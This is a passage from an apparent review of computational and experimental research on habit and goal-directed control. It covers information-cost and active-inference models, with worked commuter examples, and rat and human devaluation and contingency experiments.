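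Few models cover so many findings, but the simulations mostly reproduce the direction of an effect rather than its size. The results were also less clear in the two-stage choice task that researchers use to separate planning from model-free control. The control policy looked like a planner and the default policy like a model-free learner only under what Moskovitz and colleagues call "carefully-chosen parameterizations". With most settings, the patterns were mixed, and either policy could show either pattern. People's choices in this task are often mixed too, so the model can fit them, but this fit provides little support because the model can produce nearly any mixture.

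An earlier version of the paper, *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), varied how heavily training penalised a complex default. With a weak penalty, the default performed nearly every action correctly but was very complex. With a strong penalty, it was almost random, and the control policy had to override it constantly. The total description length was lowest when the penalty had a weight of 1. At that weight the agent was trained to minimise exactly this total, so the result confirms that the training worked but isn't evidence that brains minimise the same quantity.

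Two behaviours can be equally simple when measured by mutual information but not when measured by description length. One driver might turn left on odd dates and right on even ones, while another follows an arbitrary list that gives a turn for each date of the year, half of them left. Each driver's turns carry about one bit of information about the date, but the first policy can be described in a few words, while the second needs a list of 365 entries. The odd-and-even rule should therefore enter Moskovitz and colleagues' default much more easily, although a limit on mutual information would restrict both policies equally.

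### Is the price known in advance?

In the left-turn example, a researcher could easily fit the price of information after the fact, because some price makes the driver's behaviour optimal whether she catches 11 per cent of the unusual days or 72 per cent. But the theory also predicts from this rate how often she errs on ordinary days. If she catches 44 per cent of the unusual days, she should wrongly turn right on only 0.3 per cent of the ordinary ones. If she did so on 10 per cent of them, no price could make her policy optimal, because she would earn less than someone who always turned left.

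People often fall short of the best possible trade-off. Gershman found that those with the simplest policies earned less than they could have with the same amount of information, and most of Lai and Gershman's volunteers also fell below the optimum. The theory describes the direction of people's mistakes better than their number.

Researchers usually estimate the price of information from the choices they want to explain. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* fitted the inverse of this price to the behaviour of mice that turned a wheel to report which side of a screen showed a pattern. *Control costs, rational inattention, and retail price dynamics* (Costain, Nakov and Rodari, 2021) similarly used data from shops to calibrate a model of how shops set prices.

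Lai and Gershman found that people's policy complexity in one task correlated with their policy complexity in another, with coefficients between 0.43 and 0.57. This suggests a fairly stable trait, which could reflect either limited ability or limited willingness to make an effort. They suggest checking whether a separate measure of working memory predicts it. A more demanding test would estimate how a person trades reward against policy complexity in one task, then use that estimate without adjustment to predict her choices in another task where different actions are common.

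Some predictions don't require knowing the price. For example, any positive price implies a preference for the shared key. But these predictions still depend on measuring cost by mutual information. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proves that if other measures are allowed, rational inattention can match any model in a large standard family, as long as the person's prior beliefs stay the same. Experimenters therefore need to vary how common the situations are, as Lai and Gershman did when they showed one image three times as often.

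People also don't always want simpler policies. Lai and Gershman mention evidence that in games without an explicit reward, people may prefer complex policies that give them more control.

### Finding the best habit

To know how much attention to pay, an agent seems to need the information it is trying to avoid using, because the optimal policy depends on P(a) and P(a) depends on the optimal policy. Researchers solve this by guessing P(a), then updating the policy and P(a) in turn. In the left-turn example at a price of 0.25, an initial guess that the driver turns right on half of all days leads to right turns on 14.7 per cent of days. Using that as the new P(a) gives 8.3 per cent, then 6.4, and eventually 4.7. Every step requires the value of each turn on each kind of day and the frequency of each kind, so a driver who could do the calculation would already know far more about the road than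 she uses when acting from habit.

Lai and Gershman propose a learner that finds good habits by trial and error, much as a model-free learner finds valuable actions, without first solving the whole problem. After each action, it subtracts the action's information cost, log [π(a|s)/P(a)], from the scaled reward. If the result is better than expected, the learner becomes more likely to repeat the action in that situation.

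The learner still needs a way to set the penalty for letting its actions depend on the image. In the version that best matched how people learned, the penalty adjusts to both a limit on capacity and a target level of reward, but other versions fitted people's choices nearly as well. The learner also identifies the image exactly on every trial before limiting how much the image affects its action. A brain that worked like this would do much of the work of attending to the situation before it started to save any.

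Moskovitz and colleagues avoid this difficulty by arguing that habits help an agent learn new tasks. Their agent's default is a simple summary of its past behaviour. Having this default saves no computation, because the agent runs two networks. In their simulations, an agent that had practised travelling to some locations in a grid found the shortest route to new ones after fewer attempts than an ordinary learner with the same practice. Such a habit would be useful even if attention took no effort, as long as future tasks resemble past ones.

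## The case for a single Bayesian mechanism

The theory of information costs does not specify how quickly an old habit should fade once circumstances change. Active inference uses a very similar formula for choice and adds a learning rule in which the agent counts its past actions. Its proponents also make the broader claim that perceiving, planning, acting and forming habits all reduce free energy, so the commuter's left turn on Monday and right turn on Tuesday would come from a single process of inference.

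Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, present a version of the theory that includes habits. Their agent infers what situation it is in, scores its possible courses of action, acts, and then learns from what it did.

### Beliefs about the present

The agent starts with a generative model, which is a set of assumptions about how its observations come about. A commuter's generative model would contain:

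- hidden states, such as where she is and which building her firm occupies, with a starting probability for each
- the probability of each observation in each state, such as the chance of an empty car park outside an occupied office
- the effect of each action on the state
- a preference distribution, which gives high probability to the outcomes she wants
- a list of policies, here meaning sequences of actions, with a prior probability for each.

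Let Q(s) be her current belief about the hidden states and P(o, s) the probability that her model gives to observation o and state s together. Variational free energy is

F = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(o, s)].

The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The same quantity can take two other forms:

F = D(Q(s)‖P(s|o)) − ln P(o)

F = D(Q(s)‖P(s)) − Σ Q(s) ln P(o|s).

A divergence is never negative, so the upper form shows that F is at least −ln P(o), the surprise of the observation. F equals the surprise only when Q is the belief that Bayes' rule gives. The lower form splits F into complexity, which is how far the agent has moved from its prior belief, minus accuracy, which is how well its new belief explains the observation.

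The colleague who never saw the announcement has just reached the old building, and he believes with probability 0.98 that the firm is still there. He finds the car park empty, which has a probability of 0.01 if the firm is still there and 0.95 if it has moved. If he doesn't change his mind, his complexity is zero but his accuracy is −4.51, so F is 4.51 nats. Bayes' rule would raise his probability of a move to 0.66. That belief has a complexity of 1.95 and an accuracy of −1.60, so F falls to 3.55 nats, the lowest value any belief can give.

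### Scores for the future

To decide where to drive, the agent also needs to evaluate observations that it has not yet made. It scores each policy π by its expected free energy:

G(π) = D(Q(o|π)‖P(o)) + Σ Q(s|π) H[P(o|s)].

Q(o|π) is the distribution of outcomes that the agent expects under the policy, and P(o) is its preference distribution. The divergence between them is the risk. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the other term is the ambiguity, which measures how little the agent could learn about its state from its observations. Friston and colleagues give a noisy restaurant as an example of an ambiguous state. Lower scores are better, and for a policy with several steps, the agent adds up the scores for each step.

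Suppose the commuter's preference distribution is 0.9 for arriving on time and 0.1 for arriving late. The new route gets her there on time on 90 per cent of mornings, which matches her preferences exactly, so its risk is zero. If she takes the old route and doubles back, she is on time on 31 per cent of mornings. The risk is then

0.31 ln (0.31/0.9) + 0.69 ln (0.69/0.1) = 1.00 nat.

Her watch shows plainly whether she is late, so neither route has any ambiguity, and the new one is better by 1 nat.

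Risk differs from ordinary expected utility because the agent aims to match her preference distribution. A route that always got her there on time would have a risk of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, which is slightly worse than the route that makes her late one day in ten. This penalty for always being on time shrinks if her preference distribution gives less probability to being late.

If ln P(o) counts as the utility of an outcome, the formula can be rearranged to show that −G is expected utility plus the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states. For example, a signpost that shows a driver which of two equally likely roads is open is worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the driver is already 95 per cent sure, it is worth only 0.20 nats. An active inference agent therefore explores while it is uncertain and stops as it becomes confident, with no separate rule for curiosity. Whether a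 preference can be a kind of belief is a separate dispute.

### Eighteen drives one way and two the other

Before the agent acts, the probability of each policy is

P(π) = E(π) e^(−γG(π)) / Z,

where E(π) is the prior over policies and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The precision γ is the agent's confidence in its scores, and it rises when events go as the agent anticipated. Once a policy is under way, the agent also favours policies that explain its recent observations well, by subtracting F for each policy from the exponent. It then predicts its next observation by averaging over the policies, weighted by their probabilities, and acts to make the prediction come true.

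Suppose the commuter's model records 18 drives by the old route and 2 by the new one. If these proportions are her prior, the old route has a prior probability of 0.9. With γ at 1 and the new route better by 1 nat, the odds in favour of the old route are 9 × e^(−1), or 3.31 to 1. She therefore takes the old route with probability 0.77, although she knows the new one is better.

In general, if the new route is better by Δ nats, the odds in favour of the old one are

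(n_old / n_new) × e^(−γΔ).

The two routes are equally likely when Δ, the new route's advantage, equals ln(n_old / n_new) / γ. With counts of 18 and 2 and γ = 1, this is ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. The new route is the more likely choice only when Δ is larger than this.

| Drives by the old route | Drives by the new route | Prior for the old route | Advantage the new route needs (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
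| 18 | 2 | 0.900 | 2.2 |
| 180 | 2 | 0.989 | 4.5 |
| 1,800 | 2 | 0.999 | 6.8 |
| 1,800 | 200 | 0.900 | 2.2 |

The required advantage grows with the logarithm of the ratio of counts, so each tenfold increase in one-sided practice adds 2.3 nats. By this rule, a habit strengthens quickly at first and then more slowly. The last row shows that practice doesn't increase the required advantage if the proportions stay the same. A driver with counts of 1,800 and 200 is no more biased than one with 18 and 2, but her bias lasts longer because she would need 1,600 drives by the new route to even up the counts, compared with 16.

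The prior has the same place in this formula as the overall frequency of an action in the theory of information costs, and γ corresponds roughly to the inverse of the price of information. However, the frequency in that theory is the one the best policy would produce, whereas the prior here is a record of what the agent did, whether or not it was sensible.

### Habit as a count

*Joint modeling of choices and reaction times based on Bayesian contextual behavioral control* (Schwöbel, Marković and colleagues, 2024) equates this kind of count with habit. The paper's agent keeps separate counts for each context and infers from cues which context it is in. Whenever it follows a policy, it adds one to that policy's count, regardless of reward.

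The habit's strength depends on the starting counts. If the commuter began with a count of 1 for each route, her 1,380 drives to the old office would leave counts of 1,381 and 1, and the new route would need an advantage of 7.2 nats. If both counts began at 1,000, it would need only 0.87. Schwöbel and colleagues treat the starting count as a trait that can differ between people, and they let old counts fade. If counts shrink by 5 per cent before each drive, their total levels off at 20, however many years she has been driving.

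The agent samples policies instead of evaluating every one. It draws a candidate at random from the prior and works out how likely that candidate is to bring reward. If the candidate is more likely to bring reward than the current policy, the agent adopts it. Otherwise, the agent adopts it with a probability equal to the candidate's likelihood divided by the current policy's. It keeps drawing until it is certain enough about the policies' probabilities, then carries out the policy it adopted last. The number of draws determines its reaction time.

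Habits therefore influence hurried choices most. Suppose the new route is better by 3 nats. A driver who stops after a single draw takes the old route with probability 0.9, because her choice depends only on her prior. If she keeps drawing long enough, the probability falls to 0.31.

Monday's mistaken turn adds one to the count for the old route, which by itself would make the same mistake slightly more likely on Tuesday. But if the commuter was distracted on Monday and stopped after one draw, then thought for longer on Tuesday, the probability of a left turn would still fall from 0.9 to 0.32. The model fits both days only because the researcher can choose how much certainty the agent requires before it stops.

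Schwöbel and colleagues simulated 100 agents learning to reach a goal on a grid in four moves. Half had starting counts of 1 and readily formed habits, while the other half had starting counts of 1,000 and hardly formed any. The habit-forming agents became faster and more accurate while the goal stayed in place. When the goal moved after 100 rounds, they did worse than the others for a few rounds. In the first five rounds after the move, they reached the new goal 9.6 per cent of the time, against 16.4 per cent for the others.

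They also simulated the flanker task, in which people respond to a central symbol and try to ignore the symbols around it. People who respond quickly often give the answer that the surrounding symbols suggest, and their accuracy can fall below chance. The agents did the same, because the researchers had given them a prior that linked the surrounding symbols to responses. In a simulation of switching between two tasks, the agents were slow just after a switch. That result doesn't support the account of habit, because the researchers had set the starting counts at 1,000 and the delay came from uncertainty about which task applied.

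These results are simulations, which Schwöbel and colleagues compared by eye with published curves from human experiments. They did not fit the model to people's choices and reaction times, and the simulated curves differed in size from the human curves. Legler and colleagues' grid experiment is better evidence, because a model that counted past sequences fitted people's choices best. However, some of the repetition in that experiment was deliberate.

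Researchers could test the sampling model using reaction times. In the model, an agent with a strong prior and no information about rewards can have the same choice probabilities as one with an even prior and good information about rewards. The model predicts that the two agents will have similar average reaction times, but that the reaction times of the agent that relies on rewards will vary much more.

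### Habits that change beliefs

The agent's beliefs about the world are an average over policies, so a habit can also affect what it believes. *Everything is connected* (Adams, Vincent and colleagues, 2022) uses this to model delusions. In its simulation, an agent picks one of two cards on each of 250 trials after hearing an adviser's recommendation. The agent also decides whether to trust the adviser, which the model treats as a mental action that can become habitual. The agent assumes that each trial has a new adviser, so it can't build up an opinion of any one adviser, but it can count how often it has trusted one.

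With an adviser who was honest on nine trials in ten, an agent with starting counts of 600 picked the correct card 53.6 per cent of the time. With starting counts of 2, it was correct 72 per cent of the time because it formed a habit of trusting the adviser, which substituted for learning about the adviser.

Adams and colleagues then made the adviser mostly dishonest for 125 trials and mostly honest for the rest. An agent that regarded the feedback on its choices as 90 per cent reliable formed a habit of distrust but still judged the adviser correctly after each trial. When it regarded the feedback as only 75 per cent reliable, it misjudged the adviser on 41 per cent of trials, mostly after the adviser had become honest. Another agent, which trusted feedback even less but had starting counts of 600, made no such errors. So the errors came from the combination of a habit and weak evidence.

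This sets the model apart from model-free control, in which the stored value of an action has no effect on the agent's beliefs about its situation. The counts also rise every time the agent repeats an action, even if it doesn't want the outcome, so a bad habit can strengthen itself.

### Copying one's own behaviour

Friston and colleagues also count past policies, but they use "habit" to mean a particular kind of policy. An ordinary policy in their model is a sequence of moves, so it can require different actions in the same place at different times. The habitual policy specifies the next state from the current state, whatever the time or context. The agent learns this policy by recording the state transitions it makes while pursuing its goals.

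The simulated rat starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze. Food is in the left or the right arm, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The rat makes two moves and can't leave a food arm after entering it. It chooses among ten sequences of moves and, once the researchers allow it, the habit. Finding food has a utility of 3, and missing it has a utility of −3.

The rat knew from the start how the maze worked, but not which arm held the food. With the habit switched off, it visited the cue before going to the food in early trials. The food stayed in the same arm, and after about 16 to 20 trials the rat was confident enough to skip the cue. The researchers moved the food after 32 trials, and the rat went to the wrong arm four times before it started checking the cue again. Because it had no habit, these mistakes came entirely from an outdated belief.

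The researchers then switched the habit on and kept the food in one arm. The rat came to rely on the habit of visiting the cue before the food, which was quick to compute but wasteful, because the rat no longer needed the cue. The habit's advantage over an identical sequence came partly from its count and partly from explaining the rat's observations with less complexity, because it specified more exactly how one state followed another.

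The simulation represented devaluation as a change in the preference distribution, so that the simulated rat preferred a neutral outcome to food. After 16 training trials, the rat switched to the neutral outcome at once, before experiencing the devalued food, and later formed a new habit that suited its new preferences. After 48 trials, it kept going to the food for the remaining 16 trials, and each repetition strengthened the habit. Experimenters report the same pattern in real rats after moderate and long training, though the simulation reproduces only the change from flexible to inflexible behaviour, not the number of trials that real animals need.

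Friston and colleagues think the important contrast is between choices that depend on the agent's beliefs and choices that depend only on the state of the world. If the food moves at random, the best rule for a rat that always knows where the food is would be to go straight to it. A rat that doesn't know has to visit the cue to find out, and the simulated rat made a habit of doing so after about 16 trials. It could learn this habit only by copying behaviour that took its own uncertainty into account.

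They infer that no habit forms independently of goal-directed behaviour. This contradicts the standard two-controller theory, in which planning and stored values develop side by side. The rats with prefrontal damage that kept pressing after moderate training may be a counterexample, if they could not plan while they learned. This objection is weaker if, as Balleine and Dezfouli suggest, those rats were confused rather than acting from habit.

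### Storing the planner's answers

An agent can also form habits by remembering the results of its planning. In *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019) describe an agent that stores the probability it last calculated for each policy in each state. If a stored probability exceeds 0.9, the agent follows that policy without further calculation. Otherwise it plans in full and updates the stored probabilities.

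They tried three ways of using the store:

- The agent consults the store at the start of a trial and assumes that the context is the same as last time.
- The agent first works out which context it is in and looks one step ahead, then consults the store.
- The agent plans further ahead and stops as soon as it reaches a state for which it has a reliable stored answer.

They tested each version in a maze with four possible food locations, averaging over 100 simulations of 40 trials. The food moved after 20 trials. The agent that consulted the store immediately began to act from memory at about the fifth trial. After the food moved, the agent kept to its old route for about four trials, returned to planning, and relied on memory again from about the thirtieth trial. This version took 5.4 milliseconds of computing time per trial, compared with 6.0 for the version that looked one step ahead and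 8.3 for the one that planned further.

A driver using the immediate version would turn left on the first Monday even after reading the announcement, because she would consult her memory before considering whether anything had changed. Maisto and colleagues give a similar example of someone who is told that the coffee machine is broken and tries to use it anyway. Drivers using the other two versions would make this mistake less often, because they would first work out which building the firm now occupied.

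Reusing stored answers is safe only under four conditions. The agent must know how each policy changes its state, its preferences must stay fixed, it must visit each state only once, and one of the policies it considers must be suitable as a habit. Outcome devaluation breaks the second condition because it changes the agent's preferences. Maisto and colleagues did not simulate devaluation, but their rule implies that the agent would carry on as before until something made it recalculate. They suggest that long training makes animals inflexible because the animals come to think change is very unlikely and stop looking for it.

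The researchers chose the threshold of 0.9, which does not follow from minimising free energy. They sketch how comparing models might produce a threshold. If the stored answers are two-thirds as complex as full planning, the agent should use them whenever they are more than two-thirds as accurate. But that calculation divides accuracy by complexity, whereas free energy is the difference between them.

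### Simpler models of the world

An earlier proposal does use the subtraction. FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2014), in *Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation*, suggest that the brain has several models of its environment and averages their predictions, giving each model m a weight of

P(m|y) ∝ P(y|m) P(m),

where y is the data so far. The logarithm of P(y|m), which statisticians call the model's evidence, is approximately its accuracy minus its complexity. A driver new to town gets good predictions from a detailed model of the streets, while a simple model that links this junction to a left turn is useless until she has practised. After some months both predict her drive well, and the simple one has the advantage of lower complexity. If they are equally accurate and the simple model is 5 nats less complex, it gets 148 times as much weight.

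FitzGerald and colleagues offer this as an improvement on Daw and colleagues' theory. They find it implausible that a rat remains so uncertain about what a single lever does that it has to rely on stored values. They also object that explanations based on mental effort don't specify when planning is worth the effort. Comparing models by their evidence would determine this. It would also explain why an experienced driver starts paying attention when the brake pedal stops working, since her simple model suddenly predicts badly.

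Long practice poses a problem for their proposal, because any difference in accuracy accumulates with every observation, while a fixed difference in complexity does not. Suppose the detailed model gives each day's events a probability of 0.95 and the simple one gives them 0.94. The detailed model gains about 0.011 nats a day, which makes up for 5 nats of extra complexity in roughly 470 days. After that, more practice should make the driver plan more. FitzGerald and colleagues use this effect themselves to explain why people do so well at perceptual tasks, with which they have vast experience. Practice should therefore produce a lasting habit only where planning has no lasting advantage in accuracy, not even a small one.

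The paper contains diagrams but no simulations. It cites as support brain-imaging studies in which people leaned towards simple strategies and the brain seemed to combine the predictions of simple and complex ones. Several of the other theories would also predict a bias towards simple strategies. FitzGerald and colleagues accept that their hypothesis still needs simulations and experiments, including devaluation tests.

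### An intention without a goal

The remaining model, described in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024), does not use a list of policies. Instead, a neural network generates a simulated robot's movements from an "intention", a set of four numbers. The habitual intention depends only on what the robot has observed. To form a goal-directed intention, the robot also uses an image of its goal location and searches for an intention that would lead it to see that image. Both intentions are probability distributions, and training penalises the divergence between them.

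The robot acts on an average of its habitual and goal-directed intentions, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If the habitual intention has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the goal-directed one has a standard deviation of 1, their weights are 4 and 1. If −1 means a left turn and 1 means a right turn, a habit of turning left and a goal on the right average to −0.6, so the robot turns left.

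Han and colleagues' model saves computation by ending the search for a goal-directed intention as soon as the average of the habitual and goal-directed intentions is precise enough. When the habit is already very precise, the search stops after one step. In their simulations, the robot needed fewer steps as training went on.

The robot learned to leave a T-shaped maze using images from a simulated camera. At first, the left exit gave a reward of 1,000 and the right exit 500. After 40,000 to 320,000 training steps, the researchers cut the left exit's reward to zero and gave the robot an image of the right exit as its goal. They ran 50 simulations for each length of training and looked at the first two trials after the change. Robots trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps switched exits significantly more often, but the switch was much less evident after 160,000 or 320,000 steps. Some robots set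 off to the left and then turned round.

When learning continued, robots with more training also took longer to adapt. Habit was only part of the reason. After the change, their habitual intentions became less certain and they relied more on their goals, but their goal-directed systems were also slow to adjust. Han and colleagues think this may be because training keeps habitual and goal-directed intentions close together. If so, very long practice should slow planning itself, and experimenters who attribute all of an animal's persistence to habit would overlook part of the cause.

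Keeping the two intentions close makes planning easier, because the habit narrows the search to movements that have been useful before. Without it, a robot that can move in any direction would have far too many possible movements to search through. Han and colleagues compare this to buying a battery at a supermarket on the usual way home. They report that trained robots could plan for goals they had never practised if their earlier experience was varied enough.

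### One notation, several mechanisms

Each of the five models treats habit as part of Bayesian inference, but they disagree about what an agent stores when it acquires one.

| Model | What the agent stores | Is repetition without reward enough? | After devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friston and colleagues | Its own transitions from state to state, and how often it used the habit | Yes, once the habit exists | Simulated: flexible after 16 trials, inflexible after 48 |
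| Maisto and colleagues | The probability that planning gave to each policy in each state | No, the planner must have favoured the action | Not simulated: should persist until the agent recalculates |
| Schwöbel and colleagues | How often it followed each policy in each context | Yes | Not simulated: should persist if the counts outweigh the new difference in value |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | A simple model alongside a complex one | Possibly, if the simple model predicts well | Not simulated: should persist while the simple model has more evidence |
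| Han and colleagues | A network that turns observations into an intention without using a goal | Not tested separately, since reward also trains the network | Simulated: less flexible after longer training |

They share a notation, in which habits and goals are probabilities that an agent can combine, and for the most part an objective, which is to minimise free energy or maximise evidence. Han and colleagues, however, train their robot to minimise free energy plus a separate term from reinforcement learning, because the robot does not learn which movements bring reward by minimising free energy alone.

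Habit and planning could also share an objective and still be separate systems in the brain. The product E(π) e^(−γG(π)) would be the same if one region stored the counts, another calculated G and a third combined them. Friston and colleagues tentatively assign planning to the hippocampus and habits to other areas, including the dorsal striatum. FitzGerald and colleagues likewise expect simple and complex models to occupy different networks. Brain damage that removes habits but spares planning therefore doesn't count against these theories or favour them over theories with two controllers.

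Friston and colleagues concede that active inference in general probably makes no new predictions about behaviour, since some set of prior preferences will reproduce anything an agent does. The individual models are easier to test because each specifies what is stored. An experimenter could instruct people to repeat an arbitrary response hundreds of times without reward, then let them choose between that response and a slightly better one. If people store counts of their past responses, they should favour the practised one. If they store the results of planning, they should choose the better one, because they never had a reason of their own to prefer the practised one.

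## Do practised actions stop responding to goals?

Theories of a separate habit system usually predict that when a reward loses its value, an animal with little training will stop working for it, while an animal with a lot of training will carry on. If long practice never had this effect, there would be little need for a separate habit system, because a planner that sometimes avoids effort could explain the behaviour. Experiments have often found the effect in rats. In people, one well-known experiment found it, but most later ones have not.

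### Rats and reward schedules

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Adams and Dickinson showed this effect of practice in hungry rats that pressed a lever for food pellets, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) recount in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*.

The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of training. According to Pool, Gera and colleagues, in *Determining the effects of training duration*, rats with similar amounts of training tend to form habits sooner on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. On a ratio schedule, reward depends on the number of presses. If one press in ten pays, a rat that presses 60 times a minute earns about 6 pellets, and one that presses 12 times earns about 1.2. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. If the chance of a pellet becoming available is 0.1 each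 second, a rat that presses every second still earns about 6 pellets a minute, but one that presses every five seconds earns 4.9, which is more than four-fifths of the food for a fifth of the presses. One explanation for the faster habits is that rats on interval schedules experience hardly any connection between how much they press and how much they eat.

Even in rats, long training does not always produce a habit. Tang, Root and colleagues (2009), in *Decreased Firing of Striatal Neurons Related to Licking during Acquisition and Overtraining*, gave rats 14 two-hour sessions of a licking task. Letting the rats eat or drink their fill reduced licking by similar amounts early and late in training. Licking is part of feeding, so it may stay more closely tied to appetite than lever pressing does. A choice between two responses can also keep rats goal-directed, so experiments that offer people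 such a choice may be poorly suited to detecting habits.

### One success and several failures

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported the human version of the rat result in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (2009). They put 32 people in a brain scanner and showed them abstract pictures. One picture meant that pressing a certain key could earn M&Ms, and another meant that a different key could earn corn chips. Rewards came on the interval schedule described above. Half the people trained for 16 minutes on one day, and the other half for 96 minutes spread over three days. Each person then ate one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant and went back into the scanner for a three-minute test without rewards.

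The one-day group cut back on pressing for the food they had just eaten. The three-day group pressed about as much for that food as for the other. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, with or without one outlier whom the researchers left out of the main analysis. In the three-day group, activity in the posterior putamen, which roughly corresponds to the habit region in rats, increased with training.

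De Wit and colleagues calculated that the effect was so large that a new study would need only 16 people to have an 80 per cent chance of finding it again. They ran five experiments with 304 people in total, and the last two copied the snack task closely. For each experiment they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the table, a value of 4 means the data are four times as probable if training makes no difference to the effect of devaluation as if it does.

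| Task | People | Practice compared | Bayes factor for no training effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.8 |
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.7 |
| Pressing keys to win coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per signal, in the same people | 4.0 |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 4.0 |
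| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.7 |

The noise experiment came closest to finding an effect, but the pattern didn't follow the amount of practice. People with 96 trials per signal were, if anything, more responsive to devaluation than people with 48. The two avoidance experiments also made planning easy, because the researchers disconnected one electrode or removed one earpiece in front of the participants and told them that side was now safe.

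The snack experiments are harder to dismiss, but they differed from the original in how often people were told that they need not keep pressing if they wanted no more food. Tricomi and colleagues said this only on the first day, so their one-day group heard it shortly before the test, while their three-day group heard it two days earlier. In the new experiments, people heard it every day. De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders may have kept the three-day groups goal-directed, or that the original one-day group may have looked more goal-directed because it had just heard the instructions.

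Pool and colleagues then repeated the snack experiment in four laboratories, with five samples and 306 people. In every sample, people cut back more on the devalued food than on the other, but the amount of training made no significant difference. When Pool and colleagues combined their results with the earlier ones, the average effect of devaluation was 0.54 standard deviations after short training and 0.41 after long training. The difference was in the predicted direction but could easily have arisen by chance. A small effect of training remains possible, but one as large as the 2009 experiment suggested is unlikely. A later attempt with 123 people, who trained in a scanner as the original volunteers had, didn't find the training effect either.

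### Habits in a day, or food that people still wanted

In an exploratory analysis of individual differences, Pool and colleagues sorted their volunteers into two clusters. The first contained 94 people who clearly changed their pressing after devaluation, and the second contained 212 who changed it little or not at all. The second cluster included 68 per cent of those with short training and 71 per cent of those with long training. Pool and colleagues suggest that the task may produce habits within a day, so that two more days of training add little.

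Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think most of these people simply still wanted the food. They also argue that a habit should be stronger after three days than after one, even if it forms on the first day, and that a good test should detect the difference. In their version of the task, which uses money instead of food, 107 people trained for one or three days and were then warned that one of the two rewards would now cost them money.

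Training again made no difference, but this time most people responded to the change in value. Judging by their ratings of the two rewards, those who kept pressing for the devalued one were more likely to have misunderstood the warning. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed Pool and colleagues' data and found that persistent pressing there also depended on how much eating had reduced the food's appeal.

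These results make it hard to interpret the 212 people as a group with habits, but the money experiment doesn't show that nobody had one. A warning about losing money is much more explicit than a full stomach, so it may also have prompted people to override a habit.

Stress might also explain the conflicting results. Among the 199 people in Pool and colleagues' study who completed all the questionnaires, those with little anxiety and worry became less responsive to devaluation with longer training, while those with more did not. People who volunteer for brain scans tend to be less anxious, which might explain why the 2009 experiment succeeded. But this analysis was exploratory, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues could not reproduce the link between stress and habit.

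### When pressing stops paying

Researchers can also test for habit by changing what an action does, without changing the value of the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. During training, each person practised for 48 minutes with one shape on the screen and 12 minutes with another. They earned coins in 60 per cent of the seconds in which they responded and in none of the others. In the test, responding still earned coins 60 per cent of the time, but doing nothing earned them 90 per cent of the time.

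In the first of three experiments, with 50 people, responses per second fell from 0.90 to 0.38 for the well-practised shape and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the less-practised one. The data were about seven times as probable if extra practice had no effect as if it made people less flexible. The other two experiments didn't find an effect of extra practice either.

Unlike in the devaluation test, people kept receiving coins while Molinero and colleagues measured their responses, so they could learn from experience that waiting paid better. A habit that lasted only a few seconds would have little effect on the average over a two-minute block, so the test could miss it.

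The tests may not all measure the same thing. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) compared six tasks meant to measure habit, including the snack task, a test like Molinero and colleagues' and a two-stage choice task that measures model-free control. If all six measured one general tendency, people who looked habitual in one should also have looked habitual in the others. Nebe and colleagues found no evidence of this, and no relation between the tasks and people's reports of their everyday habits. De Wit and colleagues cite similar results from studies that compared model-free control with performance on devaluation tests. A person's score on any one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how strongly habit governs her everyday behaviour.

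Practice did affect choices in two tasks that Nebe and colleagues designed. A conference summary by Nebe, Giesen and colleagues describes data from 220 people who trained on five consecutive days. They were more likely to choose the options they had chosen often in training, and they chose them faster. The choices that tested this preference were between options of equal value, so people lost nothing by choosing the familiar one. Someone could have this preference and still abandon the familiar option as soon as it became worse.

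### Answering before a plan is ready

In a forced-response task published in 2019, Hardwick and colleagues chose when people had to respond, so that they could take away the time people need to correct themselves. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues report that in this task the same people gave habitual responses when they had to answer quickly and goal-directed responses when they had longer to prepare. Nebe and colleagues, citing this and related work, put the limit at roughly 600 milliseconds, before which people often can't overrule a practised response.

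Suppose a practised response is ready after 300 milliseconds and a planned one after 500. A person who has to answer at 400 milliseconds will give the practised response, whatever her goal. If she can wait until 800, she will give the planned one, and an experimenter who sees only that answer will conclude that she has no habit. A habit may therefore be prepared every time but usually overridden before it affects behaviour.

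This could explain many of the failures. In the snack task, each picture stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. De Wit and colleagues applied time pressure in the coin task, but people had a second to respond. After their Amsterdam snack experiment, they added a faster test in which each picture lasted 800 milliseconds, and people pressed for the unwanted snack on only about a tenth of the trials. Nebe and colleagues estimate that even 800 milliseconds is long enough to override a habit.

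Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder is consistent with this explanation. In an earlier shock-avoidance experiment, patients did as well as healthy people after three trials per signal but worse after another 30. De Wit and colleagues suggest that both groups may have formed habits during the longer training, and that the patients were less able to override them. In another study, patients' mistakes were related to how well they knew which response led to which outcome, but not to how well they knew which response went with which picture. Their mistakes may therefore have come more from difficulty with planning than from unusually strong habits.

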